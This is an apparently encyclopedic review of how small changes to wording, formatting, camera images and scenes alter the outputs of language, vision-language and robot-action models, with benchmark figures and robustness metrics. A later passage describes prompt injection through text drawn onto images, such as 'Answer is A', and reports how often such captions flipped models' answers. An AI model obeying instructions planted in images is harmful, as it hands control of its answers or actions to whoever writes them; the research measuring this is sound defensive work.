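# Sensitivity of foundation models to small input perturbations and its consequences for robots and navigation systems

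## Foundation models in robots and what counts as a small perturbation

A foundation model is a large neural network that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Robot builders use these models to interpret camera images, break requests into steps and, increasingly, compute the robot's movements. A known weakness of the models is that their output can change when the input changes in a way that should make no difference, such as when someone says "grab the mug" instead of "pick up the mug", bumps the camera or switches on a lamp. In a chatbot the result is a different answer, but a robot moves differently, and each movement changes what its camera records next, so an early error can grow.

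A large language model takes text and returns text. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and returns text, or a score for how well an image and a phrase match. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction and returns robot actions. According to *Foundation Models in Robotics* (Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues, 2026), engineers attached ready-made language and vision networks to conventional controllers between about 2018 and 2021, and the controllers still determined how the robot moved. Models that output the actions themselves followed in about 2022 and 2023.

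*Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (Valle, Segura and colleagues, 2026) describes how a VLA runs. At each decision step $t$, the model receives one or more camera images, the instruction and the current state of the robot's body. It returns an action chunk, a short sequence of actions $[a_t, a_{t+1}, \dots, a_{t+H-1}]$. The robot carries out the chunk, and the cycle repeats with new images. The length $H$ varies widely between models, and Valle and colleagues give 4 and 50 as examples.

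### Perceiver, planner, policy

*Deploying Foundation Models for Embodied Navigation* (Dorbala and Manocha, 2026) sorts the uses of foundation models in robots by how much of the job the model takes over. The request "bring me the mug from the kitchen" illustrates the differences.

As a **perceiver**, the model turns raw input into a description, and ordinary software acts on it. In VLFM, for example, a robot looking for a mug photographs the hallway, a VLM scores how well each unexplored edge of the map fits the word "mug", and a path planner steers the robot toward the best match. In LM-Nav, the language model GPT-3 extracts landmarks from the instruction, the VLM CLIP matches them to places on a map, and a separate navigation model drives the robot. A perturbation shifts the scores, and it does harm when the shift is large enough to rank the wrong doorway first.

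As a **planner**, the model writes the list of steps: go to the kitchen, find the mug, pick it up, come back. A separate controller executes each one. SayCan, a well-known example, also checks whether the robot can carry out a proposed step in its current surroundings. If a reworded request yields a different list, the robot can execute every step correctly and still fail to bring the mug. Dorbala and Manocha add that planners sometimes produce steps that make no sense in the actual house, and that replanning after a failed step is resource-intensive.

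A foundation model used as a **policy** maps images and an instruction directly to motor commands, as the vision-language-action model (VLA) RT-2 does. It produces no intermediate label or list of steps that an engineer could inspect, and a shift in the image shifts the gripper's path. Dorbala and Manocha warn that outputs can break down entirely after a small change in camera angle.

Much of the evidence on policies comes from one simulated benchmark, *LIBERO*, which Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built to study how a robot keeps learning new tasks. It has 130 household-style tasks for a robot arm, with 50 human demonstrations of each. VLA researchers now use four sets of ten tasks from it (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long) as a standard test. Scores are close to the maximum; the six models in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) completed between 96.5% and 98.1% of their episodes.

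One model can fill several of these roles. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) reports LIBERO scores for general VLMs that control the robot arm directly. A VLM trained on LIBERO alone averaged 74.4% at very high reasoning effort and 21.9% at low effort.

### What a perturbation preserves

The useful definition goes by what stays the same. Write $x$ for an input and $y^*(x)$ for the correct output. A changed input $x'$ preserves the meaning if

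$$y^*(x') = y^*(x),$$

however different the pixels or the words.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RobustVLA* that camera noise or a synonym changes neither the robot's physical state nor its task, so the best action stays the same. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, call a change "visual" if the images differ, "semantic" if the instruction differs, and also "behavioral" if an expert would have to act differently. A rephrased command is only semantic and a moved camera is only visual, but a moved mug is both visual and behavioral because the arm has to reach somewhere else. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, also separate changes by whether they alter the required action, calling those that do "counterfactual" and those that don't "nuisance".

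Whether a change counts as a small perturbation depends on the model's role. Moving a mug ten centimetres to the left doesn't change a planner's correct list of steps or a VLM's correct answer to whether the picture contains a mug. It does change the correct motion for a policy, so the policy faces a new problem rather than a harmless perturbation.

Benchmarks often mix irrelevant perturbations with counterfactual changes, which should alter the robot's actions. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends LIBERO with seven kinds of perturbation, and its "objects layout" category combines added clutter, which the arm should ignore, with moved targets, which it should follow. The benchmark also varies the arm's starting pose, which is strictly a counterfactual change as well, because an arm that starts elsewhere needs different first movements. A low score on either test is still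 a failure, but a failure to generalise to new positions rather than an overreaction to something irrelevant.

Rotation is harder to classify as a small perturbation because it can change the correct answer. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) rotated images by 30 degrees and counted how often VLMs changed their answers to multiple-choice questions. The rotation doesn't affect the correct answer to "what animal is this?", but it can affect whether a lamp is left or right of a table. If the lamp hangs almost directly above the table, slightly to the left, a clockwise rotation of 30 degrees puts it on the right, and a model that changes its answer is correct to do so. Two objects side by side at the same height keep their order. Wani and colleagues concede that questions about spatial relations are a "partial exception". As a check, they also tested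 blur and compression, which don't move objects, and the models still changed answers.

The same rotation is easier to interpret for a robot policy. Guo and colleagues rotate and shift images to imitate camera errors. The mug has not moved, so the correct motion in the room stays the same.

### Accident, damage and attack

A benign perturbation, such as a synonym or a slightly moved camera, leaves the correct output the same and isn't designed to cause failure. A corruption degrades a sensor signal. *NavTrust* (Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) imitates motion blur, lens flare, dirt on the lens and total loss of the frame. For depth cameras, it imitates the missing readings that glass causes and the false echoes from glossy corners. An adversarial perturbation is one that somebody searched for because it makes the model fail.

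Most corruptions preserve the correct action, since a dirty lens, for example, does not move the objects in front of the robot. But they can destroy the information a model needs to find that action. When Fei and colleagues replaced all camera images with black frames, success fell to nearly zero, roughly as one would expect of any policy that depends on its cameras. Failing when a synonym replaces a word in the instruction is much stronger evidence of oversensitivity, since the instruction still contains everything the model needs.

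Published labels are least reliable for distinguishing accidental perturbations from attacks. Jiang and colleagues classify malicious prompts as instruction "corruption", along with changes of tone and capitalization. Guo and colleagues group adversarial prompts with ordinary rewording. Wani and colleagues list captions drawn onto the image, such as "Answer is A", among their natural perturbations, but later interpret them as prompt injection, an attack that inserts an instruction into the model's input. Prompt injection is the better name, because for each image they picked letters that differed from the answer the model had already given.

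Studies have no common unit for a "small" perturbation. Wani and colleagues shift images by 4 to 16 pixels, and note that the same shift covers a different fraction of the picture in models that resize images differently. Jiang and colleagues set the severity of a corruption on a scale from 0 to 1 and mostly use 0.5 or 0.6. Guo and colleagues express noise as a percentage of the largest value each input or output allows. Readers can learn little from a report that a robot fails under "minor perturbations" unless they know the type and size of the change.

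### Changing too much and changing too little

A model that never changed its output would pass every test described so far, but it would be useless. An image classifier can fail by changing its output after a trivial change to the input, or by keeping the same output when the true class has changed. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed that defences against trivial changes made classifiers worse at registering changes in the true class. They also built small alterations that changed the class for human viewers while the classifier's output provably stayed the same.

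Valle and colleagues test a robot for both faults at once. They run it on an original input and on a changed one, then measure the Fréchet distance $d$ between the two paths of the gripper: roughly, the largest gap that remains when two points travel along the paths as close together as they can. After a synonym, a change in brightness or the addition of an object away from the target, $d$ should stay within a tolerance of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 metres, depending on how strict the tester wants to be. After "don't pick the apple" it should exceed the tolerance. If the target moves by $\Delta p$, they require

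$$\alpha\,\lVert \Delta p\rVert \;\lesssim\; d \;\lesssim\; \beta\,\lVert \Delta p\rVert,$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the smallest and largest acceptable response. An arm that ignores the move breaks the lower bound, and an arm that lurches breaks the upper one.

Robot arms often respond too little to changes in the instruction or the scene. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction, the success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, a widely used VLA, hardly changed on LIBERO's Object tasks. When they changed the object named in the instruction from alphabet soup to tomato sauce, success fell almost to zero, and the models still tended to go for the original target. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) replaced a bottle of salad dressing with alphabet soup but kept the instruction the same, and the arm reached for the soup. Chen and colleagues classified 381 trials in which they had altered the instruction or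 the scene for the VLA π0.5. The arm followed a behaviour it had learned in training in 69% of them and lost any coherent path in only 4%.

A model's score may stay stable under rewording either because the model extracts the same meaning from different words or because the words have little influence on what it does. Only a test that changes the meaning can tell these explanations apart.

### How researchers measure sensitivity

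For a model that picks one of several fixed answers, let $\hat y(x)$ be its answer to the original input and $\hat y(x')$ its answer to a perturbed version. Wani and colleagues define the flip rate over all $N$ perturbed inputs as

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,\,x')} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat y(x') \neq \hat y(x)\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the answers differ and 0 if they agree. Image vulnerability counts images instead of trials. With $M$ original images, and $V(x)$ for the set of tested variants of image $x$,

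$$\text{image vulnerability} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{x} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat y(x') \neq \hat y(x)\ \text{for at least one } x' \in V(x)\big].$$

They also track the margin, the gap between the log-probability of the model's chosen answer $o^*$ and that of its nearest rival:

$$\text{margin}(x) = \log P(o^* \mid x) - \max_{o \neq o^*} \log P(o \mid x).$$

The model's answer flips when a perturbation raises another option's score above that of $o^*$. If the perturbation shrinks the margin between $o^*$ and the next-highest option without reducing it to zero, the flip rate does not change.

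The flip rate and image vulnerability can differ widely on the same data. Wani and colleagues shifted each of 3,500 images sideways in eight ways, for 28,000 trials. The answer flipped in about 1,740 trials, a flip rate of 6.2%. These flips affected about 590 images, an image vulnerability of 16.8%, so each affected image averaged roughly three flips in eight tries. If flips had struck all images at random, about 40% of the images would have flipped at least once ($1 - 0.938^8 \approx 0.40$). The flips were therefore concentrated in a minority of fragile images. Because vulnerability can only rise as testers add variants, comparing it across perturbations with different numbers of variants is misleading. Rescaling had one variant per image, so both rates were the same, at 7.9%.

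The sideways shifts flipped 694 answers from right to wrong and 618 from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by only about 0.3 percentage points.

For an agent that acts, the basic figure is the success rate $S$, the share of episodes in which it completes the task. The effect of a perturbation can then appear as a difference or as a ratio:

$$\text{drop} = S_{\text{clean}} - S_{\text{perturbed}}, \qquad \text{retention} = \frac{S_{\text{perturbed}}}{S_{\text{clean}}}.$$

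A fall from 90% to 60% is a drop of 30 percentage points. Retention is 60/90, or about 0.67, so the agent has lost one third of its successes. A fall from 40% to 10% is also 30 points, but it costs three quarters of them. Jiang and colleagues average this ratio over a whole set of corruptions and call the result the Performance Retention Score (PRS). If an agent's retention is $r_1$ under the first corruption, $r_2$ under the second and so on up to $r_K$, then

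$$\text{PRS} = \frac{r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_K}{K}.$$

The ratio of corrupted to clean success rates can make a weak agent look robust. An agent that succeeds in 10% of clean episodes and 9% of corrupted ones retains 0.9 of its performance but is still too unreliable to use, which is why Jiang and colleagues also report the absolute figures.

In navigation, researchers compute retention either from the success rate or from a stricter measure that penalises detours, success weighted by path length:

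$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,\frac{L_i^*}{\max(L_i, L_i^*)}.$$

$S_i$ is 1 if the episode succeeds and 0 otherwise, $L_i^*$ is the length of the shortest possible path, and $L_i$ is the length of the path the robot took. A robot that travels 20 metres to reach a mug 10 metres away scores 0.5.

Drop and retention are both measured relative to the clean score, and a clean LIBERO score covers a very narrow range of conditions. Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, found that in 6 of the 10 Object tasks the target sits in the same place in all 50 standard starts. They moved the target by 4 to 12 centimetres and kept only the placements that a separate reference model handled at least 75% of the time, as evidence that the task remained solvable. Two VLAs both scored about 98% on the standard starts, but π0.5 succeeded in 89.5% of the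 new episodes and X-VLA in 22.1%.

A test meant to apply one perturbation may apply more than one. Ide and colleagues report that LIBERO-Plus appends its test settings to 84.7% of its instructions, so a model in a camera test may also receive stray text such as "view 0 0 100 0 initstate 381". Removing this text raised the success rates of two versions of the model SmolVLA by as much as 51.7 points and changed those of eight other models by at most 8.2 points. A poor camera-test result for either SmolVLA version is therefore partly due to the added text.

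## How wording and formatting change a language model's output

A language model works on tokens rather than letters. Software called a tokenizer cuts the text into words, word fragments and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, and the model looks up an embedding for each one. A stack of layers then updates these lists of numbers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones, so the list at the last position, the hidden state $\mathbf{h}$, depends on the whole prompt. The model converts $\mathbf{h}$ into a score, or logit, $z_i$ for every token $i$ in the vocabulary, and the logits into probabilities:

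$$P(i \mid \text{prompt}) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In many of the experiments below, it always picks the most probable token, so that chance doesn't alter the answer.

Synonyms, separators and typos all change the tokens a model receives. Replacing "mug" with "cup" swaps one familiar token for another, usually with a similar embedding. Replacing the line break between two examples with a comma leaves the content the same, but every later token can attend to the comma. A typo such as "meltde" tends to do more damage, because the tokenizer is unlikely to have an entry for it and so splits it into fragments that rarely occur together in training text.

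Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, misspelled 10% of the words in four sets of questions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B fell from 84.5% to 70.6% when they replaced letters with neighbouring ones on the keyboard, and to 56.9% when they swapped adjacent letters. Adding fillers such as "um" and "you know" lowered it only to 84.0%. Misspelled words break into fragments that draw a disproportionate share of the model's attention. To test the effect of this, they copied internal values from a run on the clean prompt into a run on the misspelled one, using 100 questions per model. Copying both the embeddings and the attention pattern recovered 45% to 71% of the lost accuracy in three of four models. Copying only the attention pattern lowered accuracy further, because the model attended to the right places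 but those places still held the wrong fragments.

Zhu and colleagues have weaker evidence that fragmentation itself lowers accuracy. In a control with Llama-3.1-8B, they compared prompts of equal length. Accuracy was 66.2% with neutral padding and 64.2% with neighbouring-key typos, but 68.2% with swapped letters, which fragment the text just as much. Neighbouring-key typos lowered the model's accuracy by 5 points in the control, compared with 18 in the main test, and swapped letters lowered it by 1 point, compared with 28. They rely instead on a regression over 4,160 examples, in which fragmentation was the best single predictor of a right answer turning wrong.

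### Hidden states of equivalent prompts

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a more general account. They combined 12 prompt templates with 500 questions from each of several datasets and ran them through 11 models of up to 4 billion parameters. A template is the fixed text around a question, such as "Choose the correct option" before it and "Answer:" after it. Let $\mathbf{h}_0$ and $\mathbf{h}_1$ be the hidden states of two equivalent prompts at some layer, $\Delta\mathbf{h}$ their difference and $y$ the correct answer token. For small differences,

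$$\log P(y \mid \mathbf{h}_1) - \log P(y \mid \mathbf{h}_0) \approx \nabla_{\mathbf{h}} \log P(y \mid \mathbf{h}_0)^{\top} \Delta\mathbf{h},$$

where the gradient $\nabla_{\mathbf{h}}$ expresses how strongly the answer's log-probability reacts to a nudge in each direction. The size of the change therefore has a ceiling:

$$\big|\Delta \log P(y)\big| \le \big\lVert \nabla_{\mathbf{h}} \log P(y \mid \mathbf{h}_0)\big\rVert \cdot \lVert \Delta\mathbf{h} \rVert.$$

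In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between the hidden states of equivalent prompts, $\lVert \Delta\mathbf{h} \rVert$, grew from nearly zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank across the layers, but its product with $\lVert \Delta\mathbf{h} \rVert$ still rose. In ResNet-101, an image classifier, the hidden states of pictures of the same class instead moved closer together through most of the network. Liu and Chu conclude that language models move the hidden states of equivalent prompts apart, so they are not guaranteed to treat those prompts alike.

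The measurements support a weaker conclusion. A high upper bound on the change in probability doesn't guarantee a large change, because the two states may differ in directions that hardly affect the answer. An approximation that holds for small differences may also be unreliable at a difference of 70. That figure isn't directly comparable with the ResNet distances, which are between vectors scaled to length 1 and so can't exceed 2. Hidden states often get longer from layer to layer, which may explain some of the growth in the difference. In the theory's favour, the average upper bound rose with an established sensitivity score within each model family. Forcing the two states to coincide at one layer also reduced sensitivity, but this is expected because the later layers then start from nearly the same point.

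In Qwen1.5-4B, typos moved the hidden state furthest, followed by changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then by synonyms. This order is consistent with how the tokenizer handles each kind of change.

Liu and Chu also fitted a regression that predicts the next token's logit from the template and the question. The template explained more of the variance than the question did in all but the two smallest GPT-2 models. This may be because the template largely determines what kind of token comes next, such as a letter after "Answer:" or a word like "The" after "Explain your choice". But a template can raise the logits of A, B, C and D by the same amount, which adds a lot of variance without changing which option the model chooses. The answer changes only when the margin between options disappears, so the template can explain more of the variance without having more influence than the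 question on the answer.

### The largest reported gaps

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known figure, a gap of up to 76 accuracy points between the best and worst prompt formats for LLaMA-2-13B. Its algorithm, FormatSpread, samples plausible formats for a task, varying features such as separators, capitals and spacing, and reports the range of the model's accuracy across them. The 76-point gap is the worst case over many tasks for a 2023 model, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a typical user would lose. Some sensitivity remained with larger models, more examples in the prompt and instruction tuning (training on requests paired with good responses). However, *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that sensitivity dropped substantially when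 a prompt contained one example instead of none, and that it was lower in instruction-tuned models than in their base versions.

Test prompts often include a few solved examples before the real question. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied only the character between those examples. They tried 30 characters, including the comma, the hash sign and the line break. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the gap in score between the best and worst characters was 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. By choosing the character, they could put any of the models at the top of the ranking. Larger size didn't reduce the gap, which on a test of common sense was 29.1 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 40 for the 70B version. Telling the model which separator to expect helped, raising Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score by 14.2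 points.

GPT-4o had an even larger gap, 45.6 points, but that gap reflects only the best and worst of the 30 characters. Across all 30, GPT-4o averaged 69.3% with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. It scored 33.0% with the question mark, which alone accounts for more than half of the variance.

### The part that comes from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. In likelihood scoring, the test software compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the options and counts the most probable one as the model's choice, without using a written answer. If a template leads the model to begin with "The correct answer is", the probability of a bare "B" is a poor guide to what it would have written. Rigid text matching can also distort results by marking a correct answer wrong for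 using a synonym.

Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy under likelihood scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged whether each written answer matched the correct one, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. The two scoring methods gave similarly stable results on the mathematics benchmark MATH, where the conventional scorer already recognised equivalent expressions.

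A judge model also has a prompt, and the wording of that prompt can change its verdicts. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two older models picked the better of two responses. Two equivalent judging prompts led to the same majority verdict on only 7 of 10 questions for one model and 8 of 10 for the other. Comparing an answer with a known solution is easier, and human annotators largely confirmed the verdicts of this kind in *Flaw or Artifact?*.

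The objection holds for large swings in average accuracy under likelihood scoring, but whether a model answers a particular question correctly can still depend on the template. Annotators marked answers to 300 questions under all 12 templates, and the verdict was the same every time for 73% of the questions. For the other 27%, at least one template changed a right answer to a wrong one or the reverse. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the verdict changed for 48%. Hua and colleagues count the 73% as evidence of robustness, but a user who asks one question in one wording may care more about the 27%. They also wrote their own templates, so their results don't show how much of the 76-point gap or the separator gap would remain under better scoring.

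### Steady averages and unsteady answers

Rewording a question, like the sideways image shifts studied by Wani and colleagues, can change many individual answers while barely changing average accuracy. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) paraphrased questions from four factual and mathematical benchmarks, discarded paraphrases that failed automatic checks of meaning, and gave the rest to 13 models. Average accuracy typically changed by 0 to 5 points. But for up to 23% of questions, the result for the original wording differed from the most common result across all wordings, and up to 47% of the paraphrase sets contained conflicting results.

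GPT-3.5 gave conflicting results within 30.8% of the sets of paraphrased questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Some of these conflicts were between a wrong answer and a refusal to answer, which matters less than a switch from right to wrong. The model's most common result across paraphrases differed from its result for the original wording on 16.5% of the questions, but scoring it by the most common result raised accuracy by only half a percentage point.

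Rewording a question changes a model's answer more often when the question is harder, because the model is less confident in its answer. Thomas and Thomas (2026), in *FormInv*, controlled for this by selecting 43 mathematical theorems that all their models judged correctly in the original wording. They restated each theorem in about six ways, for example turning "$\sqrt{x} \ge 0$" into "$0 \le \sqrt{x}$". Rewording changed DeepSeek V3's answer on 4.7% of the theorems and Claude Haiku 4.5's on 41.9%.

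Some apparent flips occur because the tester's paraphrase changed the meaning of the question. Thomas and Thomas audited 15 of their own machine-written paraphrases that altered logical connectives and found that 7 had changed the meaning. In MathCheck, an existing benchmark, they found 4 faulty paraphrases in 129 groups, and removing them moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth. In a study by Faghih and colleagues, human annotators agreed that 92% to 98% of the sampled paraphrases had the same meaning as the original, so bad paraphrases can explain only part of a 47% conflict rate.

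### Newer and larger models

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison that includes commercial models. It covers six multiple-choice benchmarks and four groups of changes: word-level changes such as typos and stray spaces, padding around the prompt such as quotation marks and line breaks, added context such as a persona, and paraphrases. For each group, the table shows how many percentage points of accuracy models lost to the most harmful change, averaged over the benchmarks.

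| Model | Word-level | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Romanou and colleagues' conclusion that commercial models are about as sensitive as open ones holds for typos but not for padding, which lowered the performance of the two commercial models far less. Commercial models were also less sensitive in *Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems* (2026), which tested how well models find information in files. Changing the file format shifted the accuracy of the top commercial models by 1.6 to 5.4 points and that of open models by 9.8 to 20.1.

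Formatting can still badly skew a 2026 model's answers. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 answered "yes" to 98.7% of the questions in one legal task when the prompt contained solved examples. With a simpler prompt, it answered "yes" to 45.5%, close to the roughly half for which "yes" was correct.

A direct comparison between model generations shows little progress in handling typos. Zhu and colleagues found that neighbouring-key typos lowered average scores across four benchmarks by 8.0 points for GPT-4o and 9.3 points for GPT-5.4 with its reasoning mode off. Swapped letters lowered them by 6.0 and 5.0 points. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4 lost 14.7 points from neighbouring-key typos and 8.7 from swapped letters, although the exact sizes are uncertain because each benchmark had 100 questions. Losses are smaller in milder tests. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), heavy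 keyboard typos in French lowered six models' scores by between 0.9 and 4.0 points.

Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning makes models less sensitive to wording. In *Brittlebench*, asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step reduced its average loss under word-level changes only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. But on a harder set of 100 theorems, Thomas and Thomas found that the two reasoning models they tested, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini, were more consistent than all the others.

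Model size also has an uneven effect. In *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) reworded requests by translating them through several languages and back into English. They calculated how much of the variation in a model's responses came from what the user wanted and how much came from the phrasing. The larger of the five Llama and Gemma models usually responded more to what the user wanted, but the gains were often modest and varied by subject.

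These studies use different prompts and scoring, and none covers the flagship models of late 2026, so there is no good measurement of whether sensitivity has shrunk overall. The most defensible reading is that formatting now does less harm to the best commercial models on ordinary tests, while typos still lower their scores by several points.

The consequences of a changed output also depend on what the model does next. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that most frontier models handled rephrased requests well on τ-bench, where only a few sequences of actions make sense. On GAIA, which involves open-ended web research, similar rephrasing caused pronounced drops for several models, because a slightly different reading of the request could start a different search. Robot planners face a similar range of tasks, from choosing among a few permitted steps to carrying out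 open-ended errands.

### Training on many phrasings

The obvious remedy is to train a model on several phrasings of each request. The master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) compared ways of doing this on four models from two families. A template that helps on one question often hurts on another, so searching for one good template would achieve little. On average, these interactions between template and question accounted for 54% of the variability in a model's results on individual examples.

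Sadrieh traced part of the difficulty to the training step, where standard training averages the gradients from different phrasings. Each gradient gives the direction and size of the change to every weight that would reduce the error for that phrasing. If one gradient would change a weight by +3 and another by −2, the average is +0.5, so the two changes mostly cancel. At least two phrasings had gradients with opposite signs for 57% of the weights, and averaging discarded about a fifth of the total gradient magnitude.

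Sadrieh's method Prompt-TIES discards the smallest gradient entries, takes a majority vote on the direction for each weight, and averages only the entries that match the majority. Prompt-DARE discards entries at random, scales up the rest to compensate, and then takes the same vote. When all of a model's weights were trained, these methods nearly halved the variance on individual examples with little loss of accuracy.

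Mixing paraphrases into the training data gave the highest average accuracy but didn't reliably make individual answers more stable. A penalty for giving different outputs to equivalent prompts didn't either, and its benefits didn't carry over to data unlike the training set. Sadrieh also tested contrastive training, which is meant to bring the hidden states of equivalent prompts closer together. Liu and Chu attribute the instability to the gap between those states. Contrastive training brought no reliable improvement, but it grouped prompts by their correct answer rather than by their meaning, so the result is only weak evidence against Liu and Chu's explanation.

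## How small image changes alter a vision-language model's answer

Before a VLM uses an image, software resizes it to dimensions the model accepts and cuts it into square patches, usually 14 or 16 pixels wide. A network called the vision encoder turns each patch into an embedding, and its attention layers mix information between patches. A connector then converts the results into the kind of embedding the language model uses for words, and the language model processes them together with the question. The image in effect becomes part of the prompt, so changing the patch embeddings can alter the hidden state, the logits and the answer, just as rewording a sentence can.

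### Pixels and patches

Let $P$ be the patch width. A pixel in column $u$ falls into patch column $\lfloor u/P \rfloor$, at position $u \bmod P$ within that patch. If the whole image shifts sideways by $s$ pixels, the two values become

$$\left\lfloor \frac{u+s}{P} \right\rfloor \quad \text{and} \quad (u+s) \bmod P.$$

If patches are $P = 14$ pixels wide and the image shifts sideways by $s = 14$ pixels, each patch keeps its pixels and moves one place along the grid. When $s = 2$, each patch loses two of its 14 pixel columns and gains two from its neighbour, so a mug handle that lay inside one patch may now straddle two. This changes nearly every embedding that enters the encoder, even though the scene is the same.

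Resizing changes the image a second time. LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, shrinks images to 336 by 336 pixels. A two-pixel shift in an image 1,024 pixels wide then becomes a shift of about two thirds of a pixel, and the software blends neighbouring colours to fill the new grid.

*Grid2Matrix* (2026) isolates the effect of how grid cells align with a vision encoder's patches. It tests how well simple classifiers can recover the cells from the encoder's output, with the image fixed at 512 pixels wide and the patches at 16. A grid with 32 cells per side puts exactly one cell in each patch, while one with 48 cells per side puts one and a half cells along each patch edge. Denser grids were generally harder to recover, but neighbouring grid sizes sometimes gave very different results. The classifiers recovered cells that lay inside one patch more accurately than cells split across several.

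Misalignment between an image and the patch grid matters more when each patch carries more detail. *How Much Information Can a Vision Token Hold?* (2026) tested DeepSeek-OCR, a model that reads text from images of pages. Misalignment had little effect on pages with little text. On denser pages, where recognition had started to fluctuate, moving the page relative to the patch grid let the model read text it had missed. For the same reason, a small or distant object should be more vulnerable to misalignment than one that fills the frame.

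The later layers only partly remove these differences. *Can't Find Waldo* (2026) placed the same content at different points on a background and compared the internal states of Qwen2-VL-2B. The states grew more alike towards the end of the vision encoder, but a clear trace of the position remained. In the language model, differences due to position appeared only in the later layers, closest to the answer.

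As with reworded questions, these changes in individual answers barely affect average accuracy. *SmoothShift* (2026), which shifts images to disrupt deliberately designed image changes, found that accuracy on ordinary images stayed fairly stable whatever the size of the shift.

### Twenty-seven versions of one picture

*Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "yes" when asked whether a picture contained two monarch butterflies, but "no" after the picture was shifted two pixels to the left. The probability of "yes" varied widely from one small offset to the next, rather than staying near 50%.

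The main test used 27 variants of each image: eight sideways shifts, eight paddings or crops, three rescalings, two rotations of 30 degrees and six short texts written across the picture. Five open models answered questions about them from NaturalBench, which pairs each question with two images that require different answers, so that a model can't succeed without using the images. Depending on the model, 4% to 9% of the variants changed the answer, and 23% to 52% of the images had at least one variant that did. For three of the five models, this share of images was close to one third.

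The "one third" includes answers changed by the written texts, some of which are instructions to give a particular answer. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the texts alone changed the answer at least once for 25% of images, and sideways shifts did so for 17%. On SEED-Bench, a broader set of questions about images, sideways shifts affected 31% of counting questions but only 14% of questions about the whole scene. This is consistent with the patch explanation, since a count can depend on a few small details.

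Answers that stayed the same when the image was changed were more often correct. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 78.7% of the original NaturalBench questions correctly, and 88% of those where its answer stayed the same. These made up 71% of the questions, which implies an accuracy of about 56% on the rest. That is little better than guessing, since most of the questions have two possible answers.

A user could perturb an image a few times and distrust an answer that changes. However, stability under image changes correlates closely with the model's confidence (0.76), so the extra runs partly duplicate that measure. They are more useful when the confidence is unreliable or the company doesn't disclose it. Rosenfeld and colleagues used the stability of small open models to predict which of Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers were correct. At 92% precision, this method identified 40% of the correct answers, compared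 with 21% using Gemini's own confidence. Since 82% of Gemini's answers were correct, the gain in precision over accepting every answer is about ten points.

All the models in this study are old by the standards of late 2026, and the two commercial ones, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, are several generations behind the current models. Sideways shifts affected 17% and 19% of their images, about the same share as for the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B, although the commercial models were tested on only 560 images.

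### Text written on the image

Written instructions had a far larger effect on GPT-4o than any shift or crop. At least one of the six texts changed its answer on 92% of images, compared with 41% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and between 9% and 28% for the open models. On average, a single text changed GPT-4o's answer 34% of the time. Some of those changes are less serious than a switch from right to wrong, because two of the texts were instructions to answer "Maybe" or "I don't know".

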